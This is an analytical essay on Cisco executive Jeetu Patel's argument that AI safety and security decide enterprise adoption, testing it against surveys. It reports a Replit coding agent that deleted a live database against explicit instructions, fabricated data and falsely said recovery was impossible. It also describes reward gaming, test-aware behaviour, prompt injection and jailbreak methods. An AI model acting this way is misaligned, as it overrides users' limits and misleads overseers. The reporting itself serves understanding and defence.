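# Jeetu Patel's case that safety and security decide how far companies adopt AI

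## Jeetu Patel, Cisco and the terms of the argument

Jeetu Patel is President and Chief Product Officer of Cisco Systems, an American company best known for its network switches and routers. Since January 2025, Patel has argued in keynotes, posts and interviews that companies hold back from artificial intelligence because they do not trust it, and that better safety and security would speed up its adoption. The argument rests on the claims that security concerns are the main obstacle and that controls like those sold by Patel's business at Cisco can remove them.

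### Patel's post

Patel joined Cisco in July 2020, according to Hart (2025) in *Cisco Systems Names Patterson as CFO, Patel as President*. Patel had previously held executive jobs at Box, which stores and shares companies' files online, and at Syncplicity, then a unit of the storage company EMC. Patel's first job at Cisco was to lead security and collaboration, the business that includes the Webex meeting service, according to Cisco's biography of Patel. In 2024 Cisco made Patel Executive Vice President and Chief Product Officer and put networking, security and collaboration under one organisation, as GovCon Wire reported in *Cisco Names Jeetu Patel as EVP & Chief Product Officer*.

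Cisco promoted Patel from Executive Vice President to President on 14 May 2025. Chuck Robbins, the chief executive, announced the promotion, effective immediately, in a Cisco blog post alongside the quarterly results, and credited Patel with nine months of pulling the company's products together. Patel's earlier statements, including those that launched Cisco's main AI security product, therefore carry the older title. Patel still held both posts when the trade publication CRN published Narcisi's (2026) interview, *Cisco’s Jeetu Patel*, on 16 November 2026.

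The portfolio covers networking, computing, chips, optics and security, along with Splunk, a company Cisco bought whose software collects and searches the records that machines produce. It includes both Cisco's AI security products and the equipment Cisco sells to builders of AI data centres. Cisco therefore has two interests in Patel's argument. It gains if companies adopt AI faster for any reason, and it gains again if they come to believe that security lets them do so.

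### Why a network company sells AI security

Cisco sold security products before 2020, but without much focus on them. Techzine's *Cisco AI Defense enables secure deployment of AI*, which draws on an interview with Patel, dates the change to his arrival that year. Cisco then created the Security Cloud, a common platform for its security products, and launched XDR, which helps security teams detect and investigate attacks. In 2024 it added Hypershield, which can enforce security rules inside servers and network switches. All three use AI to protect ordinary computer systems. Patel told Techzine that Cisco had to do this before it could protect AI itself.

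Patel separates two tasks that the phrase "AI security" covers. In The CyberWire's July 2025 podcast *Machine-Scale Defense and the Future of Cybersecurity*, he described one as using AI to defend at the speed of automated attacks, and the other as securing the models, agents and applications that companies run. His argument about adoption concerns only the second. A hospital, for example, could have excellent AI-driven defences against hackers and still be afraid to give an AI system access to its patients' records.

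Cisco's commercial reasoning starts from its position in the network. When an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot, or a company's own software sends a question to an AI model, the data travels over a network, and Cisco already has equipment and software at many of the points it passes. *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (Cisco, 2024) proposes adding AI security checks to those existing flows, so that customers would not have to build a separate system. The value to a customer depends on how much of its AI traffic goes through points that Cisco controls.

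The post announced that Cisco was buying Robust Intelligence, a start-up that began with a group of Harvard academics in 2019, according to Sequoia Capital's *Robust Intelligence*. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) reports that Cisco had invested in the company a couple of years earlier and did not disclose the purchase price. The deal became public on 26 August 2024 and closed on 24 September.

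Robust Intelligence automatically tested AI models for weaknesses and sold what CX Today's *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup* calls an AI firewall, which checked all of a model's inputs and outputs. According to CX Today, Cisco bought the company because Cisco's customers were eager to introduce generative AI but had stalled over new security concerns. Patel later made a similar argument.

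On 15 January 2025, less than four months after the deal closed, Cisco announced AI Defense, a product for finding, testing and guarding the AI systems inside a company. According to Techzine, Cisco built it from the ground up over about nine months and integrated Robust Intelligence's technology into it. That would mean the project began in the spring of 2024, before the purchase. But two of the product's three main parts, automated testing and live checking, match what Robust Intelligence already offered. The third finds which AI tools a company's staff and developers are using, with or without permission.

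Techzine also reported that Patel hoped AI Defense would give customers another reason to choose Cisco's platform and drop the separate security products they buy elsewhere. He added that it would work alongside other vendors' products, an assurance aimed at buyers who worry about depending on a single supplier.

### The main occasions

Patel has made the case mostly at Cisco's own events and at RSAC, the security industry's large annual conference in San Francisco.

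- **January 2025, Palo Alto.** Cisco's first AI Summit, with Patel as master of ceremonies, as Cisco (2025) recounted. SiliconANGLE's *Unpacking Cisco AI Defense* (2025) counted about 150 guests, including executives from some 40 of the Fortune 100 companies. Cisco announced AI Defense and put it on sale from March.
- **April 2025, San Francisco.** RSAC 2025. In an interview there, Futurum's *Cisco* (2025), Patel presented Foundation AI, a research team with the Robust Intelligence staff at its core, and its first project, an AI model specialised in security that anyone may download.
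- **June 2025, San Diego.** Cisco Live 2025, the company's yearly conference for customers.
- **February 2026.** The second AI Summit.
- **March 2026, San Francisco.** RSAC 2026.
- **June 2026, Las Vegas.** Cisco Live 2026. Cisco (2026) released Cloud Control, a single platform for running a company's networks and other systems, with tools for building AI agents. Patel took questions beside Robbins in front of about 100 journalists and analysts, by the count of Kovar (2026), in *Cisco Execs To Partners*.
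- **October 2026, Vancouver.** Partner Summit, for the firms that resell and install Cisco's products, which Cisco held from 26 to 28 October. The centrepiece, wrote Gillin (2026), in *Cisco expands AI-driven network management and offers new partner incentives*, was Model Foundry, a service for adapting Cisco's own AI models to a customer's data. Patel's November interview with Narcisi looked back on this event.

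### The basic terms in one example

Suppose a furniture retailer puts an AI assistant on its website to deal with customers. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The retailer rents the model from an AI laboratory and lets the assistant read the returns policy and look up orders.

A customer asks a store's AI assistant about returning a sofa after 40 days. The policy allows 30, but the assistant invents a 60-day rule and tells the customer to go ahead. This is a failure of **safety**. An AI system is safe if it does not cause harm or act against its operator's intentions, and it can be unsafe even when no one is attacking it. An assistant that insulted customers, or told them to mix two dangerous cleaning products, would also be unsafe.

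Such failures are hard to eliminate through testing because language models are non-deterministic, so the same question can get different answers each time. Ordinary software that passes a test normally keeps passing until someone changes the code or the system around it. A language model might answer the sofa question correctly 99 times and give the invented rule on the hundredth. In the McKinsey podcast interview *Security and AI’s potential to protect*, Patel described the difficulty as building predictable business systems on unpredictable models.

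**Security** means that attackers cannot manipulate an AI system or make it leak data. If a stranger talks the retailer's assistant into revealing another customer's home address, the assistant's security has failed.

One way to do this is **prompt injection**, which means hiding instructions in material that the AI system reads. The attacker might email a complaint that includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, to copy the customer's recent orders into the reply. A person wouldn't see it, but the model receives the retailer's instructions and the attacker's email as one run of text and has no fully reliable way to determine which to follow. In jailbreaking, a related trick, the user uses arguments to get the model to break its rules. In the Futurum interview, Patel gave the example of a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb but may do so when the user claims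 to be writing a film script.

So far the assistant only talks. If the retailer lets it issue refunds, change delivery addresses and order replacements, it becomes an **AI agent**, a system that plans and takes actions with software tools. If an assistant that only talks invents a 60-day rule, an employee can still apologise and correct the mistake, but an agent may already have sent the money.

A **guardrail** is a check outside the model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those that break a policy. The retailer could scan incoming emails for hidden instructions, stop any reply that contains a card number, and send every refund above $200 to an employee. AI laboratories also train models to refuse certain requests, but their standards differ, so a company that uses several models gets several sets of rules. "You can't rely on that alone," Patel told Techzine. An outside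 guardrail stays in place when the retailer changes models, but it can miss a cleverly worded attack or turn away an honest customer whose message looks like one.

The retailer can test how well all this holds up by **red teaming**, which means attacking its own system to find the weaknesses before others do. Testers try a few hundred tricks and record the share that work, known as the attack success rate. Cisco uses software to generate the attacks, which it says takes seconds where people might need weeks. Patel told Futurum that within 48 hours of the release of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Cisco's testers had reached a success rate of 100%, using prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A low rate is less informative than a high one like this, because it shows only that these particular attacks failed, and a more inventive attacker might still succeed.

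### Two meanings of "safety"

Patel tends to say "safety and security" together. Cisco distinguishes them most clearly on a product page, where it defines AI security as protecting sensitive data and computing resources from unauthorised access or attack, and AI safety as preventing harms from consequences that an application's designer did not intend. It presents both as business risks with financial, reputational and legal consequences. A Cisco slide for a conference session lists hate speech and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) under safety, and prompt injection and data theft under security. The retailer's invented 60-day rule is a hallucination, so it falls under safety, while the leaked address falls under security with data theft.

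Some cases involve both safety and security. If hidden text in an email causes the assistant to abuse the next customer, an attack has caused a safety failure. Cisco has since moved towards this view. Its *The New Baseline for AI Security* criticises treating safety and security as parallel tracks, and describes attacks, system behaviour and harm to users as interconnected. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly argues that widely used catalogues of AI threats cover too little of the overlap between harmful content and attacks.

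Alignment researchers use "safety" differently. They study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and whether a model's own aims are sound. If the retailer's assistant had extra training that rewarded it for every complaint it closed, it might learn to solve customers' problems, but it might equally learn to wear customers down until they gave up, or to mark open cases as resolved. A filter for rude language and card numbers would pass the assistant in either case. Alignment researchers worry most about a model that has learned the wrong aim and can also recognise when people are testing it, because it could behave perfectly under red teaming and differently afterwards.

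Cisco's definition is broad enough to include an aim that nobody meant to instil, since that is an unintended consequence. But the examples on its slide are bad outputs, and the products it sells are designed to address them. Patel does sometimes speak of much more powerful systems. At the launch of AI Defense, in an interview for Comms Business' *Innovating fearlessly*, Patel said that superintelligence, a machine that exceeds humanity's collective cognitive ability, was "in sight", and warned of a whole new class of risks. The proposed solution was one set of guardrails for every application. An alignment researcher would ask whether guardrails can contain a system cleverer than the people who wrote them.

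The retailer has a smaller problem, and guardrails are attractive there because they work without anyone knowing the model's goals. A $200 limit on refunds works the same way whether the assistant is confused, hijacked or pursuing a goal of its own, as long as the rule can detect the harmful act. The problem gets harder as a company hands over more work. Patel told Narcisi that people do not feel they can delegate work to an agent "in a trusted way". Someone who delegates in that sense relies on the agent in situations for which nobody has written a rule, and the retailer's question then starts to resemble the alignment researcher's.

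## Patel's argument that trust decides how far companies adopt AI

Patel makes different steps of this argument in different places, including an interview and a blog post. The summary below combines statements he made in 2025, mostly before AI agents became the main topic of discussion.

1. AI models are unpredictable, so a company cannot know in advance how one will behave in every case.
2. A company uses many models, and they keep changing.
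3. The developers of those models apply different standards, so no single developer's safeguards cover everything the company runs. It needs a common layer of safety and security across all of them.
4. Companies without such a layer do not trust AI with important work, and they hold back.
5. Therefore better safety and security speed up the adoption of AI, although security used to slow the adoption of new technology.

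Patel told Futurum that hallucination can be a feature when someone wants a poem but is a bad idea in cybersecurity. He worries more about companies that build their business around a model. In April 2025 he wrote on Cisco's blog that attackers who compromise such a model could manipulate millions of decisions at once, whereas in older breaches they stole data or disabled a system.

Another argument for a common layer is that responsibility for safety is divided. Weaknesses can be in the model or in the application around it, and developers, vendors and users each look after only a part, according to AI Defense launch material published in Manila Bulletin. In SiliconANGLE's *Balancing innovation and ethics* (2025), a Cisco-sponsored interview segment, Patel said that companies could not rely solely on model providers for safety. For example, the developer of the furniture retailer's model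 does not know about the retailer's $200 limit on refunds.

Drew Hintz, who leads product security at OpenAI, reached Patel's conclusion through slightly different reasoning. Hintz said at Cisco Live that guardrails let companies use agents faster, according to BizTech's *AI Could Help Security Teams Move Faster, Say Cisco and OpenAI Leaders* (2026). But Hintz counted both the behaviour that developers build into their models and outside controls, such as restricted access, as guardrails. Patel's premises require only that developers' safeguards are not enough by themselves. They don't establish who should supply the rest, and a company with good engineers might build its own.

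Patel argues that companies need a common layer of safety and security for AI, and that they hold back without one. The argument depends most on the second claim, which is about why managers decide as they do. Zeus Kerravala, an analyst who wrote about the launch of AI Defense for SiliconANGLE, offers some anecdotal support for it. At three events that week with about 50 IT executives, Kerravala found that security was the main thing holding most of them back. Kerravala also observed that when IT departments say no, employees find a way around them. A manager's distrust may therefore keep AI out of official projects without keeping it out of the company.

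Patel's argument implies that security speeds adoption by removing an obstacle, which works only if a company already wants AI and nothing else is stopping it. Patel has sometimes claimed more. In a 2025 keynote covered in ITPro's *RSAC Conference Day One*, he said security was already becoming one of the largest accelerators of AI adoption. In his blog post that week, he predicted only that the right approach would accelerate it.

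He also told Futurum that AI was the first technology that security had helped spread. A year later, Patel said on Cisco's blog that the industry had once made the internet trustworthy enough for commerce. If so, AI is not the first case, but the precedent makes it easier to believe that security can help a technology spread.

### What agents change

Patel's 2026 post opens with a thought experiment about a company that can hire 1,000 expert colleagues who never tire. The company cannot check their references and must give them access to all its systems on the first day. They follow instructions literally, do not know right from wrong and face no consequences for mistakes. "What are you going to do, fire an agent?" Patel asked in the accompanying keynote, according to ITPro's *Enterprises need to think of agents as ‘digital co-workers’*.

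Patel wrote that the worst case with a chatbot is a wrong answer, while the worst case with an agent is a wrong action, and some actions are irreversible. This slightly overstates the difference, since a person who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a medicine can also suffer permanent harm. But that person had a chance to check the advice first, whereas an agent can act before anyone checks.

Having more agents makes this worse. In SiliconANGLE's *Cisco’s warning on agentic AI* (2026), Patel estimated that companies could eventually have between 10 and 1,000 agents per worker. At the low end, a company of 1,000 people would have 10,000 agents. If each performed 100 actions a day and only one action in 100,000 went wrong, the company would still have ten wrong actions every day. Most would be trivial, but the company couldn't know beforehand which would be serious.

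Patel often compares agents with teenagers. They are very intelligent and resourceful, he said in Chain of Thought's *Parenting Your AI Agents for Best Results* (2026), but have no fear of consequences and do not always have the judgement to know right from wrong. A teenager told only to have fun may end up taking drugs, but one with clear limits and someone ready to step in can have fun safely. Patel applied this comparison to an incident that the podcast's host described as an autonomous cyberattack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In Patel's account, the agent was following an order to beat a test and was not malicious.

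Asked in June 2026 about the wrong way to deploy agents, Patel told journalists to treat an agent like a 13-year-old, with more permissions than a five-year-old but fewer than a 25-year-old, according to Reframed's *Enterprises want AI Agents*. The comparison is useful because it directs attention to safety failures. It also leads Patel to a practical rule that an agent's permissions should grow with the ability it has demonstrated.

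Parents, however, extend freedom to the same child year after year, while a company's supplier may replace the model behind its agent. Patel told Chain of Thought that a new model might arrive every three or four months. After a replacement, some of the agent's good record comes from the old model. This creates a tension in the argument, because the constant change that makes a common layer attractive also makes past performance a weaker guide to future performance.

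### Trusted delegation and the tools access paradox

Patel wants companies to achieve trusted delegation, which means handing work to an agent with justified confidence in what it will do. The confidence needs to be justified because a company that trusts its agents without good reason will delegate quickly and find out its mistake later.

Patel, speaking to Narcisi, called the obstacle the "tools access paradox". An agent needs access to a company's tools to be of much use, but the company will grant that access only if it trusts the agent. Withholding access also makes it harder to establish trust, because watching an agent use the tools is one of the best ways to learn whether it deserves trust.

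Patel advised the journalists in Las Vegas to start with small jobs, such as checking the morning's email and preparing notes for meetings. He compared access to a house, where some people get the door code and others get a key. At first a human should be "in the loop", meaning that the agent stops and waits for approval. Later the human can be "on the loop", watching the agent work and able to intervene. Patel suggested that after an agent has done a task 50 times, the platform could offer to let it continue without asking.

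Fifty successes in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If failures are independent, an agent that fails at 5.8% of its tasks still has about a 5% chance of completing 50 in a row (0.942^50). A perfect record over 50 tasks therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a failure rate of almost 6%. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that takes meeting notes, but it is hardly acceptable for one that handles refunds.

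The paradox is also less severe when a company can grant an agent some permissions and withhold others. Conor Bronsdon, the host of Chain of Thought, told Patel about an agent that can draft, archive and delete emails but cannot send them. Bronsdon gets useful work from it without having to trust it to write to anyone. Outside limits like this offer a second route to delegation because they reduce how much trust a company needs. Patel calls this action control. Cisco's commercial case depends on it, since a vendor of guardrails can sell limits more easily than it can sell a good track record.

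### The coding agent that deleted a database

Patel's "favorite" example in the 2026 post concerns an investor who used an AI coding agent during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. The agent had been told to change nothing without permission. According to Patel, it ran database commands anyway, deleted a live database, tried to hide this with fake data and then apologised. He wrote that "an apology is not a guardrail."

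Patel named nobody, but the details match what happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin was building an app on Replit, where users describe what they want and an AI agent writes the code. SaaStr's own account supports the core of the story. After more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted a database of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, despite eleven warnings in capital letters against making changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion on 20 July and called it "unacceptable" in a statement that NDTV reproduced.

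Patel's account of the fake data is less well supported. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained on 17 July that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and the posts about the deletion came later. Gizmodo also dated the agent's admission of being "lazy and deceptive" to the day before the deletion. At least some of the fabrication therefore cannot have been an attempt to hide the lost database. SFist (2025) told the story in the same order as Patel, so he may have followed press reports.

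The best-documented falsehood after the deletion was instead the agent's claim that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin recovered it, so the case is a poor example of an irreversible action, although SaaStr wrote that the false claim nearly prevented the recovery. The agent's confession is also weak evidence about the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorised commands, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not that explanation is correct.

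No attacker was involved, so this was a failure of safety. The freeze existed only as instructions in a chat. Replit offered no way to enforce it, according to SaaStr, and kept test and live data in a single database that the agent could reach directly. Replit then separated the two. Its agent now works on a development database by default, according to Replit's documentation, and changes to that database do not affect live data.

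This supports Patel's view that companies need controls outside the model. Such a barrier would have prevented the deletion, which eleven warnings failed to stop. But the barrier is fixed, and Patel told Chain of Thought that agents are too clever for static rules and will soon bypass them. It also came from the platform's own maker, without a common layer across many models. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that organisations should enforce the governance professional developers already know and never rely on AI guardrails alone.

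The case gives mixed evidence about adoption. SFist reported that Lemkin kept using Replit after what he called "mega improvements", which fits the idea that better controls keep customers. But SaaStr advised companies to restrict such tools to prototypes and non-critical applications until the industry matures, which is the kind of reluctance Patel describes. One person's project cannot show how common either reaction is. Patel also wrote, without giving a source, that there were already thousands of examples of agents going wrong.

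### How strong the claim is

In January 2025 Patel called safety and security "one of the key impediments" to faster adoption, in CRN's *Cisco Amplifies AI Security With AI Defense*. But in an interview after his promotion to President that May, he said, "Infrastructure is the thing that's actually holding AI back right now" (CXOTalk's *How to Build an AI-First Enterprise, From Culture to Code*). He added that there was no shortage of appetite for AI, and that people cut back because the infrastructure was not readily available. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear is the main constraint.

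Patel (2025) named an infrastructure constraint, a trust deficit and a data gap in *3 obstacles to agentic AI adoption and how to overcome them*, an article for the World Economic Forum. He repeated the list at Cisco's AI Summit in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Cisco CEO talks of increasing trust in AI*. He put infrastructure first and said the world lacked enough power, computing capacity and network bandwidth. Trust came second and the data gap third. He said developers were running out of public, human-made material to train models on. Later that month in New Delhi, he spoke of a "context gap" instead of the data gap, according to New Kerala's *Cisco President Warns of AI's 3 Big Roadblocks* (2026).

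Patel made a much stronger claim at RSAC in March. In a Cisco survey, 85% of companies were trying out agents and 5% were running them in production, and he attributed the whole gap to a trust deficit. Cisco (2026) was more cautious in its press release for the event, calling AI security "a top barrier to agent adoption". In November Patel told Narcisi that safety and security could prevent AI from reaching its full potential, then described a long-term shortage of supply and the need to make AI economical.

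The strength of Patel's claim seems to depend at least partly on the occasion. He made the boldest version at a security conference, and the claim has not grown steadily stronger over time. Cisco also sells something for each of the obstacles, so Patel has little commercial reason to rank them consistently.

The claims about trust and infrastructure can both be true, since infrastructure limits how much AI the world can run and trust affects which work a company gives it. But Patel also told Narcisi that customers instantly consume any new supply. If so, when a hospital holds back from using AI, a bank can use that capacity instead. More trust would then change who uses AI and for what, but would have less effect on total use until supply catches up with demand.

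Security can add to the shortage of computing power. ITPro reported that at RSAC 2025 the researcher Paul Kocher questioned a start-up's plan to use AI to check another AI process. He asked whether the approach could scale if every query generated further queries to check its inputs and outputs. A small filter may add little computation, but a shared layer that used a large model to examine every action would draw on the same scarce computing power.

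Cost is a bigger problem for Patel's argument. In August 2026 he told Chain of Thought that in most enterprises tokens, the units of text by which companies commonly pay for AI, cost more than the value they deliver. He blamed companies' inexperience more than the models, and warned that customers might pull back. He also said that building agents was still too difficult. A company that drops an agent because it loses money will not bring it back just because it has become safer. Patel's statements support the view that trust is necessary for important work, but they do not establish that it is the main thing missing.

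### Claims that evidence could settle

Some of Patel's argument can be tested. If most stalled projects were held up by cost, bad data or disappointing results, security would not be the main obstacle. If better controls speed adoption, companies that install them should move agents into daily use sooner than similar companies that do not. Comparing a single customer's progress before and after it buys a product would prove little, because agents are improving anyway. A common layer of safeguards also has to stop failures that the models' own safeguards miss, without blocking so much legitimate work that employees avoid it.

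Other statements are closer to salesmanship. Patel said at RSAC 2026 that the difference between delegating and trusted delegation is the difference between bankruptcy and market leadership, and Cisco (2026) repeated the line in its own coverage. "It is literally that stark," he told SiliconANGLE. Most companies are neither bankrupt nor market leaders, and Patel did not say when the others would have to become one or the other. He also described AI as the "hardest challenge in the history of cybersecurity" without offering a measure of difficulty. The unpredictability of models would be a serious problem even if some earlier challenge had been harder.

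Patel's rhetoric is also in tension with his argument. In March 2026 he called companies' caution a rational response to a genuine security problem, but in August he said that those waiting on the sidelines were making a strategic error and would become irrelevant. The statements are compatible only if companies can learn on low-stakes work while they wait for better controls, as he had advised in Las Vegas.

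When Narcisi asked about the next 12 months, Patel said Cisco should make "material progress" on customers' ability to trust AI, and then make AI economical for them. He did not say what would count as material. One fair measure would be the share of companies that let agents take consequential actions without prior approval, counted now and again in November 2027.

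## Whether security is the main thing holding companies back

Patel's main evidence for a trust deficit is an 80-point gap in Cisco's survey of senior IT and security leaders at its own customers. In its press release of 23 March 2026, Cisco said that 85% of those surveyed were experimenting with agents and 5% had moved them into production. SiliconANGLE took the same figures as proof that security had become the "defining barrier" to large-scale adoption.

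### What the 80 points contain

Cisco's research post on the survey describes both figures differently than Patel does. In the post, 85% of companies are "experimenting with, piloting, or deploying" agents and 5% have them in "broad production". A company whose agents do real work in one department therefore counts towards the 85% but not the 5%, so it is included in Patel's gap as if it were stuck.

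There may be many such companies. Cisco's infographic of the results, *Agentic AI is here. It's time for security to catch up* (2026), appears to show 30% in early experimentation, 28% running pilots, 22% in limited production tests, 5% in production and 15% with no plans. If so, 27% already had agents doing at least some live work. The gap also includes companies that had only just started experimenting, which may not be held back by anything.

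The infographic reports that 59% of organisations consider security the biggest barrier to adopting agents. This is Cisco's most direct support for Patel because it compares security with other barriers. But if the 59% covers all respondents, 41% did not put security first. Only 20% of respondents fall outside the gap (5% are in production and 15% have no plans), so at least 21% must be in the gap and see a different main barrier or none. Even on Cisco's figures, security cannot explain the whole gap, although a broader idea of trust might.

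The research post attributes nearly the same figure, "nearly 60%", to security leaders alone. That would make it weaker evidence about companies, since security leaders work on security problems and may not know about other barriers, such as finance refusing a budget. It would also mean that about four in ten of them did not name security as the main barrier.

The infographic gives no sample size. If 100 customers answered, the 5% would be five of them, and the true share among all Cisco's customers could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, even if the sample was random.

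Some details support Patel. Companies use the few agents in broad production almost entirely for internal work, such as IT operations and financial analysis. Customer-facing agents remain in pilots, which Cisco attributes to their unpredictable behaviour and exposure to attack. But the industries adopting agents fastest are financial services, healthcare, technology and manufacturing, which Cisco notes have the most to lose if something goes wrong. If fear were the main obstacle, these industries might be expected to lag, unless they also have the most to gain.

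### Cisco's other surveys

Six months before the RSAC announcement, Cisco commissioned the research firm Omdia to survey 650 executives in six countries. Cisco's *The Race to Agentic AI* reports that 19% of their organisations were using agents in production, 64% were piloting them and 17% planned to within a year. Adoption is very unlikely to have fallen from 19% to the announcement's 5% in six months, and the two figures are based on different samples and definitions.

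Omdia's production figure is 19% and the customer survey's is 5%, but different meanings of "production" could account for the whole difference. Omdia's sample contained only executives with a stake in their organisation's agent strategy, and no organisations without plans. Removing the 15% without plans from the customer survey raises its figure only to about 6%. Also counting limited production tests raises it to about 32%, which is more than Omdia's 19%.

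Cisco also drew a different conclusion from the Omdia survey, that infrastructure would "make or break" the use of agents. The executives estimated that 60% of the employees due to work with agents lacked the skills. Cisco counted security as part of infrastructure, and 62% of executives struggled with tasks such as managing agents' identities and protecting data in transit. But 55% were undecided about whether governance worries should slow them down at all.

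A month later, Cisco (2025) published its AI Readiness Index, a survey of 8,000 senior IT and business leaders at organisations with more than 500 employees. The barriers it named were rising workloads, too little computing capacity and scattered data. Only 26% had robust GPU capacity (GPUs are the chips that run most AI), and 64% struggled to bring their data together. Fewer than a third could detect or prevent AI-specific threats, which Cisco listed as another warning sign.

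Cisco's index is relevant to Patel's claim that security speeds adoption, but it cannot isolate the effect of security because the best-prepared companies were ahead in other ways too. The best-prepared 13% of organisations were four times as likely to move pilots into production, and three-quarters of them were fully equipped to control and secure agents, against 31% overall. But 77% of them had also settled what they wanted to use AI for, against 18% overall, and they had better networks, firmer budgets and clearer plans.

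A Cisco survey of 3,472 technology leaders in March and April 2026 offers better support for Patel. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 61% were waiting for greater confidence in their security before expanding their use of AI. The respondents themselves connected security with waiting, although the figure doesn't show whether they were also waiting for cheaper models or better data. Nearly 90% had already added security controls to their AI tools. Many companies with such controls were therefore still waiting, either because the controls weren't good enough or because the companies wanted a kind of confidence that such controls don't provide.

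### The case for reliability

The main rival explanation is that agents are not yet reliable enough. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a ten-step task without error about 90% of the time, and a 50-step task about 61% of the time. Even without an attacker, someone has to check the results, and the checking can use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

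The best evidence for this view comes from people who build agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results use the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Asked for their top priority in development, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, robustness and the ability to scale. Another 17% chose compliance, and 3% chose governance.

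Compliance and governance are not quite the same as security, so these figures alone do not show that reliability ranks above it. In the interviews, which are more direct evidence, teams said they put quality and correctness before security and got much of their security from design choices, such as letting an agent read data but not change it. Most also let their agents take no more than ten steps before a human intervened.

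Pan and colleagues studied people who were already building agents, which leaves out those whom security fears stopped. If a hospital's security office rejects an agent before anyone builds it, there is no team to interview and no system to survey. Pan and colleagues recruited through events at Berkeley, an online course and their own professional networks, and they present their results as a record of leading practice, not as an estimate of what holds companies back in general.

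This reply weakens the study as evidence against Patel without making it evidence for him. The study does contain some signs that security matters to projects that survive. In five of its 20 cases, fitting an agent into older systems with their existing security and compliance requirements limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it. Docker's *The State of Agentic AI* reports that security is the top barrier at every stage of adoption, including among organisations already building agents. Docker sells tools for running software in isolated containers, so it also has an interest in that finding.

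Drew Breunig puts the reliability view more bluntly in *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025). He argues that reliability is the barrier and that the best way to achieve it for now is to scale back ambitions. He relies partly on the Berkeley-led study, and Pan and colleagues thank him for his feedback, so his argument is more an interpretation of their evidence than a second source.

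A later survey by the technology news site VentureBeat suggests that companies' confidence can fall as well as rise. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. The July figure was 75%, according to *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026). A 19-point drop in a month is suspiciously large and may partly reflect who answered. The survey question is also about whether companies trust their own tests of an agent, which they can doubt without fearing an attacker.

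### Data, skills, cost and unclear returns

Other explanations concern the companies more than the agents. At Cisco's AI Summit in February 2026, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, said many companies had begun trials without good criteria for success. Patel called security a "prerequisite for adoption" at the same event, but also said the industry was struggling to show a consistent return on investment, according to TechTarget's *AI security worries stall enterprise production deployments*. These statements are compatible because security can be a prerequisite without being the main obstacle.

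Garman's point has some later support. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, November 2026) covered a report in which over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. Better security would not have saved projects that lacked a clear purpose.

Cost is harder to judge. Kelly (2026), in *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*, describes rising costs and disappointing productivity gains as major hurdles in McKinsey's annual survey, but adds that they have not made companies less willing to invest. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed found the cost of running a model negligible compared with the cost of the experts whose time it saved. Those projects were successful, however, and a company may discover the expense only after expanding its use of AI. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid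 Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that only 26% of organisations could see in real time what running AI at scale was costing them.

The McKinsey survey makes the claim that almost no companies are making progress less convincing. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. "Scaling" is a looser standard than broad production, but large companies were clearly making progress. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%, and the cost of expertise seems at least as likely a reason for that as fear of attack.

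Surveys that ask managers to choose from a list of obstacles give Patel more support, though their answers depend heavily on the question. KPMG, an audit and advisory firm, has run a quarterly survey of American business leaders that could serve either side:

| Survey | What KPMG asked about | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025) | Risks and barriers to a generative AI strategy | Data quality 82%, cybersecurity 78%, data privacy 62% |
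| KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q4 2025* (2025) | Challenges in deploying AI | Cybersecurity, then data privacy, then data quality |
| KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026) | Barriers to demonstrating a return | Difficulty scaling 65%, skills gaps 62%, measuring indirect benefits 59%, privacy and cyber risk 58% |

In the last of these, privacy and cyber risk had fallen from 74% in one quarter, while difficulty scaling had nearly doubled from 33%. Companies' real problems probably do not change that fast. In KPMG's separate worldwide survey, *Global AI Pulse* (2026), data privacy and cybersecurity led the barriers to expanding AI at 42%, ahead of data quality at 34%. This favors Patel's case, but the 42% combines two concerns in one answer and is still less than half.

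A further problem with software vendors' surveys is that the vendor chooses the options. DataRobot, which sells a platform for building AI systems, surveyed 413 practitioners and leaders in highly regulated industries for *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (2026). Security risks were the top barrier to mission-critical agents at 73%, ahead of integration with older systems at 56% and cost at 43%. This strongly supports Patel's case as it applies to companies where mistakes are most expensive.

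Confluent, which sells software for moving data between systems, surveyed a much larger group of 4,625 IT leaders. Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* reports that 69% cited skills as an obstacle, 68% the reliability of language models, 66% data, and 65% governance, risk and compliance. These figures are too close together to single out one of the four as the main obstacle.

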